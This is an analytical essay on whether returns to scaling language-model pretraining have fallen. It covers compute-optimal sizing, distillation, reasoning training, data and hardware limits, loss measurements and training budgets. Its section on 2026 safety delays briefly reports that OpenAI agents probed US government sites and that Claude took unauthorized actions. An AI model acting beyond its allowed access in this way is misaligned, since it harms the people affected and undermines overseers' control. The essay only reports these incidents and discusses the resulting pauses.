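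The corrected formula gives a rough estimate of how much lower Meta could have pushed the loss by training a larger model. With Llama 3's compute, the compute-optimal model would have had about 230 billion parameters and trained on 4.6 trillion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 1.965 for Llama 2 70B, 1.930 for Llama 3 70B and 1.920 for the larger model. So Llama 3 70B got about three quarters of the available improvement over Llama 2 70B, and it takes less than a third as much compute to run as the larger model would. The true share is probably somewhat lower, since the formula underestimates the loss of overtrained models, and Meta's data differed from Chinchilla's.

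This looks like a good trade for a company with many users. It is also a real example of a developer keeping a model small while larger ones are still better, as Hao and Merrill's economic model predicts.

Reasoning models made the trade more attractive. In one of Erdil's examples, a model writes ten tokens of reasoning for every token that the user sees. If we ignore prompts, it reaches 2.5 trillion served tokens after showing users only about 230 billion. Users also have to wait for the reasoning to finish, so speed matters more than it did when a model only had to write as fast as people read.

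Erdil does not think this pressure will keep models small forever. As hardware gets cheaper, the optimal model size grows, and a larger model may make better use of a large inference budget because it is less likely to lose track of a long problem. Erdil estimates that even 2024 chips could have served a model 50 times the size of GPT-4 at about $3,000 per million output tokens. Customers would have been hard to find, since at that price the model starts to compete with hiring a person. Erdil guesses that most customers would do better with a model of 1 to 10 trillion parameters that reasons for longer.

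### Distillation, synthetic data and sparse models

Distillation means training a small model to imitate a larger one. The simplest way is to have the large model write a high-quality dataset and train the small one on it. A developer with access to the large model's internals can also, for example, train the small model to match the probabilities the large one gives to every possible next token. Erdil thinks OpenAI and Anthropic probably used distillation to make GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

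If so, the size of the released model is a poor guide to the size of the largest model its developer has trained. The developer may release the larger model late or never. In late 2024, The Decoder reported that Anthropic no longer had a release date for Claude Opus 3.5, a large model it had planned for that year. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said around the same time that the small Claude Haiku 3.5 already matched the original Opus 3 and was faster and cheaper to run. Amodei did not say that Haiku was distilled, but the example shows why a customer might not miss the larger model.

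Distillation is weak evidence against falling returns. A small model can gain by imitating a large one only if the large one is better at something, so developers who rely on distillation have a reason to keep training large models, though they may have little reason to sell them.

Synthetic data, which is text that a model has generated for training, lets a developer spend more compute on each training token. If a model with 400 billion active parameters generates a trillion tokens at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, that takes 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on those tokens takes 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP. If the developer trains on only the best tenth of the tokens, generating the data takes about 19 times as much compute as the training run.

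The 6ND rule counts only the final run, so it leaves all of this out. Epoch AI also asks whether the small model's training compute should include the compute used to train the large one, a question with no obvious right answer. A developer that moves compute from training to data generation can appear to have stopped scaling both model size and training compute while its R&D compute keeps growing.

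A dense model uses all its parameters to process each token, while a sparse model has a small component called a router that sends each token to only a few experts. Adding experts therefore increases the total parameter count without adding much compute per token.

A developer that switches from dense to sparse models can therefore use fewer active parameters without giving up the benefits of size. This switch probably explains much of the decline in active parameters since Llama 3.1 405B. It is not evidence of falling returns, and it favours models with more total parameters.

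### Reasoning training in place of pretraining

Developers gained their most important new option around September 2024, when they learned to use large amounts of reinforcement learning to train models to reason. Before then, according to Epoch AI, most language models used about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. If pretraining used 100 units of compute and post-training used 1, tripling pretraining would add 200 units, compared with only 2 for tripling post-training. Epoch AI estimates that with the new methods, tripling post-training compute improved a model at least as much as tripling pretraining compute did.

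Reasoning training let a developer cut pretraining compute by about a factor of ten and get the same performance, which reduces total compute from 101 units to 11. Epoch AI calls the factor of ten a rough estimate that is based on limited data and varies by benchmark. Reasoning training helps more with mathematics and programming than with remembering obscure facts, so performance can't be the same on every task.

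This is Epoch AI's main explanation for why GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI could have applied as much reasoning training to a model of GPT-4.5's size. But large models are slower to run through the practice tasks, which makes each experiment longer and more expensive. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors to release soon, and it may not have had the high-quality post-training data it needed. So it took a smaller model and improved it as far as it could in the time available.

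Of all the reasons to stop enlarging models, shifting compute from pretraining to post-training looks most like falling returns, but it doesn't show that returns to pretraining have fallen. It implies that additional compute was improving models more in post-training, which could be true even if pretraining was still yielding its usual returns.

The advantage should also be temporary. Epoch AI mentions an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pretraining compute, post-training would reach the same level in eight months, and tripling it would then take about as much additional compute as tripling pretraining. Epoch AI wrote in September 2025 that such growth probably couldn't continue for much more than a year, and expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6. If so, the period when developers can scale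 up post-training with relatively little compute should be ending about now. GPT-5.5's jump in trivia scores in spring 2026 fits this account, though a larger model at that point could have had other causes, such as better hardware.

### Is there enough text?

The reasons given so far are all compatible with normal returns to scaling, but a shortage of good text would not be. In the Chinchilla formula, scaling can shrink two terms, and adding parameters reduces only one of them. The other depends on D, the number of training tokens. If D stops growing, that term stays the same however large the model becomes.

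Running out of text lowers the returns to compute gradually at first. Suppose a developer starts from Chinchilla and increases compute a hundredfold. The part of the loss that scaling can remove falls by 56% if parameters and text grow together, and by 42% if the developer has no more text and puts all the compute into parameters. The drop in returns is clear with the next tenfold increase, which removes 34% of what is left if text keeps growing but only 10% if it doesn't.

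A text shortage is a poor explanation for why models shrank. A developer that has run out of text but still has compute should make its models larger, since size is the only thing left to increase. Developers instead made them smaller and used far more text per parameter than before. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, Llama 3 70B on about 210, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on about 670 per active parameter.

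V4-Pro also gives some idea of how much text is available in 2026. DeepSeek found 33 trillion tokens for it, more than twice as many as Meta used for Llama 3 two years earlier. At 20 tokens per parameter, that would be enough for a dense model with 1.65 trillion parameters. Training such a model would take over 30 times as much compute as V4-Pro did, so DeepSeek was evidently limited more by compute than by text.

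Companies with more chips will reach the data limit sooner. A compute-optimal dense model trained with 10^27 FLOP would need about 58 trillion tokens, which seems within reach because it is less than twice DeepSeek's supply of 33 trillion. One trained with 10^28 FLOP would need about 180 trillion, which may not be within reach without a great deal of synthetic or repeated text. These estimates don't account for quality, and DeepSeek's supply probably includes some text that a developer would want to replace. Better text can help stretch the supply. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a finding that the best number of tokens per parameter is lower for higher-quality data.

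A shortage of text therefore does not seem to limit most developers yet, but it could start to limit the largest training runs within a year or two. Epoch AI adds that reinforcement learning has its own shortage, of environments, which are practice tasks with a way to check the result. People have to build these. The shortage of environments may be the tighter limit for now, though it restricts post-training and not model size.

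### Memory, networks and the supply of chips

To serve a model quickly, an operator has to keep all its parameters in the memory of chips that can communicate fast. At one byte per parameter, GPT-4's estimated 1.8 trillion parameters take up 1.8 trillion bytes. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips holds about 1.1 trillion bytes, so GPT-4 would need two servers. Data moves much more slowly between servers than inside one. In 2025 operators began installing large numbers of Nvidia's NVL72 racks, which link 72 chips with about 13 trillion bytes of memory in total. One of these racks could hold a model of 10 trillion parameters at one byte each.

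Training takes more memory than running the model, because the chips also have to store information about how each parameter is changing. A common arrangement uses about 16 bytes per parameter, or 160 trillion bytes for a 10-trillion-parameter model. That is the memory of about 1,100 H200s, a small part of a training cluster with tens of thousands of chips. Communication is the harder problem, because chips have to exchange intermediate results many times a second, and a slow network leaves expensive chips idle. In a sparse model, the experts that a token needs may also be on different chips.

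These limits can make a large model too expensive without making it less capable, so they do not imply falling returns. They fit the timing of the pause fairly well. GPT-4-sized models were awkward to serve on the hardware of 2023 and 2024, and sizes appear to have grown again as the larger racks arrived. In 2026, memory does not seem to be a serious obstacle to models of about 3 trillion parameters, since Moonshot AI can offer Kimi K3 at an ordinary price.

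The number of chips is a tighter constraint. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that in September 2026 OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because heavy use of its Astra model had left it short of compute. A company that is turning away customers can't easily spare chips for a long pretraining run, or for a larger model that needs more chips for every answer.

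### Delaying a run for safety

In 2026, developers also began to hold back training on purpose. OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models in September after a security incident. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company planned to resume once it was confident in additional safeguards.

Anthropic had paused some of its own training by the start of that month. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and gave its pretraining researchers safeguard and security tasks. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work.

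*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) then made a general case for slowing down, for two reasons. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, and this progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control them. The second is a security incident with OpenAI's agents earlier in the year, which Amodei thinks could have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable. Amodei thinks every leading company should act as if the incident had happened to them.

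In the essay, Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access similar to employees'. He also proposes that companies and governments in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei considers the extra time valuable because today's models, unlike those of 2023, are capable enough to study for deception and other failures. He adds that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

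On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the delay as one of the steps Anthropic has taken voluntarily, and proposes a law with five elements, including mandatory testing and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from the essay saying that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the parameters a thief would need to copy the model. No incident had prompted the decision.

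Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to safety-related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research on more capable models.

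Delaying a training run need not change the size of the model. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) notes that Anthropic's other research and development continues. If the compute used in the largest runs grows fivefold a year, it grows by about 20% in six weeks, so a developer that starts six weeks late is about 20% behind schedule in compute, or about 10% in compute-optimal model size. It could even train a larger model than it had planned, because more chips may have arrived in the meantime.

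Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a cap, meaning a rule against training a model above a certain number of parameters. On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei wants to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Both proposals would restrict what a model can do, so a small, well-trained model could break a limit that a large, badly trained one stayed within.

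The delays of 2026 can't explain why models stopped growing in 2023. If delays become longer or more frequent, they could affect the next few years and make flat model sizes even harder to interpret. In explaining the delays, the companies also assume that their next models will be considerably more capable. A developer that expected little from a larger model would have less to fear from it. If the stated reasons are the real ones, they are some evidence that the companies don't believe returns have collapsed.

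### Was cost the real motive?

Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suspects commercial motives behind the calls to slow down, and remarks that an expensive race to build the largest models may not be the best sales pitch. Hsiao (2026), in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, explains that AI companies have to pay for repeated rounds of research and for the infrastructure to serve a growing number of customers, so a slowdown that all of them joined would give them some financial relief. Hsiao adds that public evidence does not establish cost as the motive.

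OpenAI fits the suspicion better than Anthropic does, because it was discussing a slowdown with its staff in the same month it ran short of compute for subscribers. Anthropic's shares, by contrast, began trading on 19 November after an initial public offering that raised $81 billion, according to Ortutay. Anthropic announced the delay eleven days later. Lack of cash is therefore an unlikely reason, but Anthropic could still have been short of compute if nobody could deliver more chips until the following year.

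Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, suggests that Anthropic may have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the next weeks on post-training anyway. In that case, the announcement made an ordinary gap between runs look like a sacrifice. Others replied that Anthropic had made several sacrifices at once, including the staff moves, and that an employee would probably expose a fake delay. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is true if Anthropic would otherwise have started in November, which Archimedes questions.

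The best evidence of why Anthropic delayed would be records of how it used its chips between November and January. If it used them to serve customers or to post-train a finished model, it gave up little by delaying, although the delay could still have made the world safer. If it used them for alignment experiments, or held back a pretraining run that was ready to start, the safety explanation becomes much stronger. Outsiders can't see these records, but Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, who might be able to check them.

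What ends the delay will also matter. Anthropic could publish the security and alignment standards for the new run, as it apparently set criteria for its reassigned teams in September. A delay for safety should last until the company meets those standards, even if that takes longer than planned, while a delay caused by a chip shortage should end when the chips arrive. If pretraining starts in January as scheduled and Anthropic never explains what improved, it will be hard to dismiss the suspicion that safety wasn't the real reason.

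A company trying to save money, or one that had stopped believing in larger models, would be expected to shrink or cancel the run. A six-week delay would do little to cut spending or to move away from larger models. Anthropic is now a listed company and has to report its finances every quarter, so a lasting cut in its spending on compute should show up in 2027. If spending keeps rising and the January run is larger than the last one, neither cost nor falling returns will look like a good explanation for the delay.

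## Do bigger pretraining runs still make better models?

Developers might stop enlarging models for several reasons, but only falling returns would mean that scaling had stalled. The direct test is to compare larger and smaller pretraining runs. In November 2024 outsiders had little to compare, because hardly any released model had clearly used more pretraining compute than GPT-4. So when The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that month that OpenAI's next large model had disappointed the company, outsiders had little public evidence to check the reports against.

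### Orion becomes GPT-4.5

OpenAI called the model Orion internally. Within weeks, a policy paper, Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), cited "growing evidence" that pretraining "may be hitting a wall", and noted that lawmakers in the United States, Europe and China were still writing rules that assumed the opposite.

On 27 February 2025 OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that it "won't crush benchmarks", according to Fortune's *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5—but ‘Orion’s’ capabilities already lag competitors* (2025). OpenAI wrote that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model", but said that testers found it more emotionally intelligent and that it made up less information.

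The blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* describes the poor reception of GPT-4.5. OpenAI's launch video drew attention to how little the model improved on GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 also did worse than o3-mini, a reasoning model that was 50 times cheaper. A month and a half after the launch, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4.5.

OpenAI's product may have disappointed because its base model (the model after pretraining but before post-training) predicted text worse than the scaling laws implied. Or the base model may have predicted text as well as expected, and the product disappointed because smaller models with better post-training were already on sale. Only the first would be a failure of pretraining, and in early 2025 nobody outside OpenAI could tell which had happened.

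### Small models that beat large ones

The AI researcher Sara Hooker makes a broader case against scale. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) asks whether bigger is always better, because some laws apply extra rules to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Her later essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing quickly.

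*The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, an investor's blog post, cites two examples from Hooker's essay. Llama 3 8B beats Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with only 4.5% of the parameters. Hooker also plotted two years of submissions to a public leaderboard for open models and found a systematic trend of smaller models beating larger ones.

Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon, which is striking even after allowing for training data. Meta trained Llama on 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the 6ND rule, training Llama took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about a fifth of Falcon's 3.8 × 10^24. Yet the corrected Chinchilla formula predicts that Llama would be clearly worse, with a loss of 2.02 compared with 1.93 for Falcon.

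Something outside the formula must have more than made up the difference. Falcon came out in September 2023 and Llama 3 in April 2024, and Meta probably had better text and better post-training. Both would have helped a larger model too. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on the same amount of text as the 8B model and released it on the same day, and the 70B model was much better.

BLOOM dates from 2022, and its developers trained it on only about two tokens per parameter, a tenth of what the Chinchilla rule recommends. When a small model beats BLOOM, the result shows how undertrained BLOOM was for its size.

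If methods improve every year, a small new model can outperform a large old one even though size helps in any given year. A leaderboard that covers two years mixes the effects of size and better methods. If a small and a large model from the same date, trained on the same data with the same methods, performed equally well, that would be evidence that size no longer helps.

Hooker's point about thresholds still holds despite this objection. If a model trained with 7 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 is better than one trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP in 2023, a law that uses a fixed amount of compute to identify dangerous models will soon miss some of them.

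### An extrapolation from eight Llama models

Meta's Llama 3 family comes closer to a fair comparison. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* treats it as a natural experiment. In 2024, Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, so the post assumes that Meta's methods barely improved over that period. It fits a relationship between pretraining compute and benchmark scores, then uses it to predict GPT-4.5's scores.

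The prediction needs a figure for GPT-4.5's compute, which the post takes to be ten times GPT-4's. It estimates GPT-4's compute in three ways:

- Reports gave GPT-4 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion training tokens, which comes to about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP.
- Other reports had OpenAI using 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for three months at 33% efficiency, which comes to about 2.0 × 10^25.
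- GPT-3 took 3 × 10^23, and compute has grown about a hundredfold with each full GPT generation, which implies 3 × 10^25.

The post uses an estimate of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4's training compute and ten times that, 2.5 × 10^26, for GPT-4.5. At that level of compute, GPT-4.5's scores were on or above the Llama trend. A second calculation gives much the same result. It starts from GPT-4's actual scores and adds the improvement expected from ten times the compute and two years of better methods, assuming efficiency quadruples each year.

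The evidence from these eight models is limited. The family has only five sizes, because three of the models have 70 billion parameters and two have 8 billion. Meta made the two smallest by cutting down larger Llamas and distilling from them, so their scores partly reflect compute used to train other models. Llama 3.3 70B also did much better than the first Llama 3 70B, mainly because of better post-training, so pretraining compute alone doesn't determine a model's score even within the family.

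The trend also has to be extrapolated a long way, because GPT-4.5 used between six and seven times as much compute as the largest Llama, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The result depends on the benchmarks too. When the best models already score close to 100% on a test, the predicted gain is small, and almost any strong model will appear to be on trend.

A reader commented that post-training has become more effective, and perhaps more focused on the benchmarks people care about, which makes it very hard to compare GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 without access to their base models. The extrapolation is still reasonable evidence that the gains from pretraining haven't collapsed, since GPT-4.5 should have fallen visibly below the line if it had gained nothing from ten times the compute. Detecting a smaller shortfall would require measuring the base models.

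### OpenAI's measurements of its base models

OpenAI published such measurements in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the prediction error of OpenAI's base models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and of an unreleased internal model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants AI companies to use this kind of number in shared safety standards, and thought this goal justified showing competitors where OpenAI stands.

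The number is called log-perplexity, and it is the same thing as the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. Take a text, look up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average:

log-perplexity = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Suppose a model gives probabilities of 50%, 80% and 25% to the next three tokens in a text. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.22 and 1.39, and their average is 0.77. A perfect predictor would score zero. Perplexity is e raised to the average, here about 2.2, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens each time.

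OpenAI used code from its own codebase that it had held out of training. Holding it out matters because a model can score well on text it has memorised. Code is much more predictable than ordinary prose, so the losses are lower than the values near 2 that the Chinchilla formula gives.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic two weeks later. (Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, was the lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper.) oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese digest of Kaplan's reply, lists four of OpenAI's models with their log-perplexity and their scores on AECI, an index of general capability:

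| Model | Log-perplexity of base model | Typical probability of the correct token | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40.5% | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 40.5% | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 40.6% | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 41.6% | 137 |

The third column converts each log-perplexity back into a probability (strictly, a geometric mean). GPT-4.5's advantage over GPT-4o is 0.028, or about 3%.

The scaling laws predict only a small drop in loss, even for such an expensive model. With GPT-4's reported 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens, the corrected Chinchilla formula gives a loss of 1.901. With ten times the compute, split equally between parameters and data, it gives 1.873, a drop of 0.028.

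The exact match is luck, because the formula describes dense models and ordinary text, and the table compares GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o instead of GPT-4. But the formula shows that an improvement of a few hundredths is normal for a tenfold increase in compute at this scale. The older formula from 2020, which had no constant for the unpredictability of text, predicted a drop of 11%, or about 0.10, so anyone who expected that from Orion would have been disappointed.

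GPT-4.5's place in the sequence is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on any formula. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that the base models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 differed little, though those two came out almost three years apart. GPT-4.5 was the exception, and it scored about the same as GPT-5.5, from spring 2026. So OpenAI's newer, smaller base models took more than a year to catch up with the large one. If size and compute had stopped mattering, GPT-4.5 should have been about as good a predictor as the models released just before and after it.

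OpenAI may also have given GPT-4.5 different training data, so size and compute may not account for the whole difference. But this result is hard to reconcile with scaling having hit a wall in 2024. The flat stretch around GPT-4.5 isn't evidence of a wall either, because a run of models that doesn't scale up pretraining can't show what scaling it up would have done. Most of those models were no larger than GPT-4, and some probably shared a base model, as GPT-4o and o1 appear to.

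### The sudden drop in 2026

After the flat stretch, OpenAI's log-perplexity fell quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a paper for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, fits two straight lines to the released models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

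In the roughly nine months between the break and the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, the steeper line falls by about 0.12. That is more than the trend fell in the previous three years and about four times GPT-4.5's advantage over GPT-4o. The internal model, which Cotra and colleagues left out of the fit, is even better. Raschka thinks the data support his argument from the year before that pretraining was "not plateauing, but it's boring", while reinforcement learning got most of the attention.

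OpenAI's plot has time on the horizontal axis, however, and several things improved over that period. Models may have become larger, the training text may have become better or contained more code, and researchers may have found algorithms that learn more from the same data, all of which lower the error. Raschka would like to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. If all the models lay on one smooth curve, compute would explain the drop in error. If the 2026 models lay well below the curve through the older ones, better data and algorithms would have to explain the rest of the drop.

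GPT-4.5 allows a rough version of this test. If ten times the compute lowers log-perplexity by 0.028, a drop of 0.12 takes more than four tenfold increases, or over 10,000 times the compute. OpenAI can't have scaled up that much in nine months. So unless GPT-4.5 was an unusually poor use of compute, most of the 2026 improvement came from something other than longer or larger runs. A METR researcher quoted by Mowshowitz also thinks that gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the recent acceleration.

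Model size could still have contributed more than compute did, because a sparse model can gain total parameters with little extra compute. GPT-5.5's jump in trivia scores suggests that OpenAI added parameters this way. But log-perplexity began improving earlier, with GPT-5.3, while trivia scores stayed flat through GPT-5.4, so the first part of the improvement in log-perplexity probably had little to do with size.

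In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) offers the fairly mundane explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved its problems. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then OpenAI also had far more chips than its earlier pretraining runs had used. If a large run takes three or four months, the five or six months between Spud and the base model of GPT-6.2 would have been enough for another scale-up or two. gw doesn't insist that this explanation is true, but calls it the hypothesis to beat.

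If gw is right, the line is steep partly because OpenAI is catching up on delayed ideas and using spare chips, and it should flatten once both run out. The flat years would also have been the result of poor execution at one company.

#### Could the drop be an artefact?

Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but grants that it's possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the held-out dataset is small.

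One known problem is the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, which OpenAI changed with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer divides the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token carries more information and is harder to guess. An equally good model would then score 0.905 instead of 0.86. That difference is larger than GPT-4.5's advantage, so the switch could hide real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It can't explain the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

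Another objection is that OpenAI tested its models on code, and newer models train on more code, so they could have improved on this test without becoming better at predicting anything else. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. It measured how well their base models predicted code, web text and a miscellaneous mix, all newer than the models' training data, and corrected for differences between tokenizers. The three measures agreed closely, and using one rather than another to predict capabilities made little difference. That weakens the objection, though OpenAI may have shifted its training data further towards code than the developers of these models did.

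### Anthropic's loss curve and Mythos

Kaplan published a curve of pretraining loss for Anthropic's models, and it falls over time, as OpenAI's does. Only the slopes of the two curves are comparable, because each company measures loss on its own code. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes three unreleased models at the end of Anthropic's curve, from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than earlier ones, and its capability score is well above that of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model.

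Around the same time, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that people overestimate how much compute the company uses. 机器之心 reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including models that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, often far less.

If GPT-4.5 took about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than half as much compute. Yet the best of them are far more capable than GPT-4.5. This is the strongest evidence yet for Hooker's view that compute alone is a poor guide to how well models from different years perform.

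Claude Mythos may not show that scaling still works, though many people took it as proof because it combined impressive capabilities with a high price and a rumoured 10 trillion parameters. McCandlish spoke of most models, so Mythos could be an exception. But even a 10-trillion-parameter model could be trained with less than 10^26 FLOP if it were sparse. If it were trained on 33 trillion tokens, as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, it could use up to about 500 billion parameters per token and stay below that threshold.

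Mythos could thus be very large, efficiently trained, or both. Its strong results are compatible with normal returns to size, but measuring those returns would require comparing it with a smaller model that Anthropic trained at the same time in the same way. Still, falling loss at two companies makes it unlikely that pretraining in general has stopped producing gains.

### Why a better predictor can be a disappointing product

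Customers buy models only after post-training, and they compare them with whatever else is on sale at the time. The four OpenAI models in the table show how much difference post-training makes. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same log-perplexity, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the capability index. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the best base model of the four, but it scores only 10 points higher than GPT-4o.

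According to oaoage, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Anthropic gained those 10 points without a better base model, and the gain was about as large as the one OpenAI got from GPT-4.5.

So GPT-4.5 could have improved as much as expected from pretraining and still have been a bad purchase in February 2025. People remembered the leap from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and expected another one. But OpenAI had released many improved models between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, as *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* notes, so GPT-4.5 was much less surprising.

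The post adds that pretraining and reinforcement learning help each other. It quotes Amodei saying Anthropic scaled up its early models because smaller ones weren't smart enough for training with human feedback to work well. It also cites evidence from open models that reinforcement learning works much better on models with more pretraining compute. If that holds at the frontier, GPT-4.5 was an incomplete test of bigger pretraining runs, because it never received the reasoning training that made o1 and o3 strong.

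An average over tokens also doesn't show which predictions improved. Most tokens in a program are easy to guess, such as closing brackets and repeated names. Suppose a new model raises the probability of the correct token from 10% to 40% on one token in every 50, and is unchanged on the rest. Its log-perplexity falls by 0.028, the same as the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. If those tokens are where a programmer has to make a decision, the new model will be much more useful. Log-perplexity would fall by about the same amount if the model instead multiplied the probability of every correct token by 1.03, but users might not notice any change.

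The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026, when OpenAI's log-perplexity started to fall much faster but two broad indices of capability did not show the same break in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers have suggested that models differ in how well they use many output tokens. Log-perplexity measures only how well a model predicts the next token, while a reasoning model may write thousands before it answers. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that had less review than its usual reports.

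To estimate how much a better base model still matters, Ivanov used the log-perplexity and release date of each of the 19 open-weight models to predict its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Together, the two factors explain 90% of the variation in scores. Among models with equally good base models, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models over the same period.

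About half of the progress (52%, with a range from 35% to 75%) would therefore have happened without better prediction, through better post-training and longer reasoning. The other half came with better base models. Ivanov is unsure whether the split is the same for closed models. Even for open models, the split doesn't separate the effect of larger runs on prediction from that of better data and algorithms.

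## What happened to the budgets for training frontier models?

Larger pretraining runs still produce better predictors, yet OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's spending on research and development nevertheless more than doubled between 2024 and 2025.

"Compute spending" can mean what a developer spends on the final training run, on all R&D compute including that run, or on R&D and inference compute combined.

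### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training compute was about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a little over twice GPT-4's. That is plausible for a leading model of its time, but the estimate comes from outside OpenAI and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. If OpenAI had kept increasing compute a hundredfold per generation, GPT-5 would have needed well over 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an earlier attempt at GPT-5.

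GPT-4.5's compute is also uncertain. In one list, Epoch AI estimates it at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, barely more than GPT-5's, and labels the figure low-precision. For at least some models on the list, Epoch inferred compute from benchmark scores. That method assumes that compute improved scores by the usual amount, so it is a poor guide to a model for which that is in dispute.

For a study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI used physical evidence. It estimated the number of Nvidia H100 chips in the training cluster partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. The run probably lasted from May to September 2024. Multiplying the chips by the hours and the rental price gives the cost:

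| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Days of training | 90 | 165 |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 |
| Chip-hours | 86 million | 396 million |
| Cost | $130 million | $1.2 billion |

The first three rows show Epoch's 10th and 90th percentiles. The three values are unlikely to all be low or all be high, so the last row overstates the uncertainty. The middle of each range (about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12 per chip-hour) gives a cost of about $390 million. If the errors are independent, there is roughly an 80% chance that the true cost was between $200 million and $750 million.

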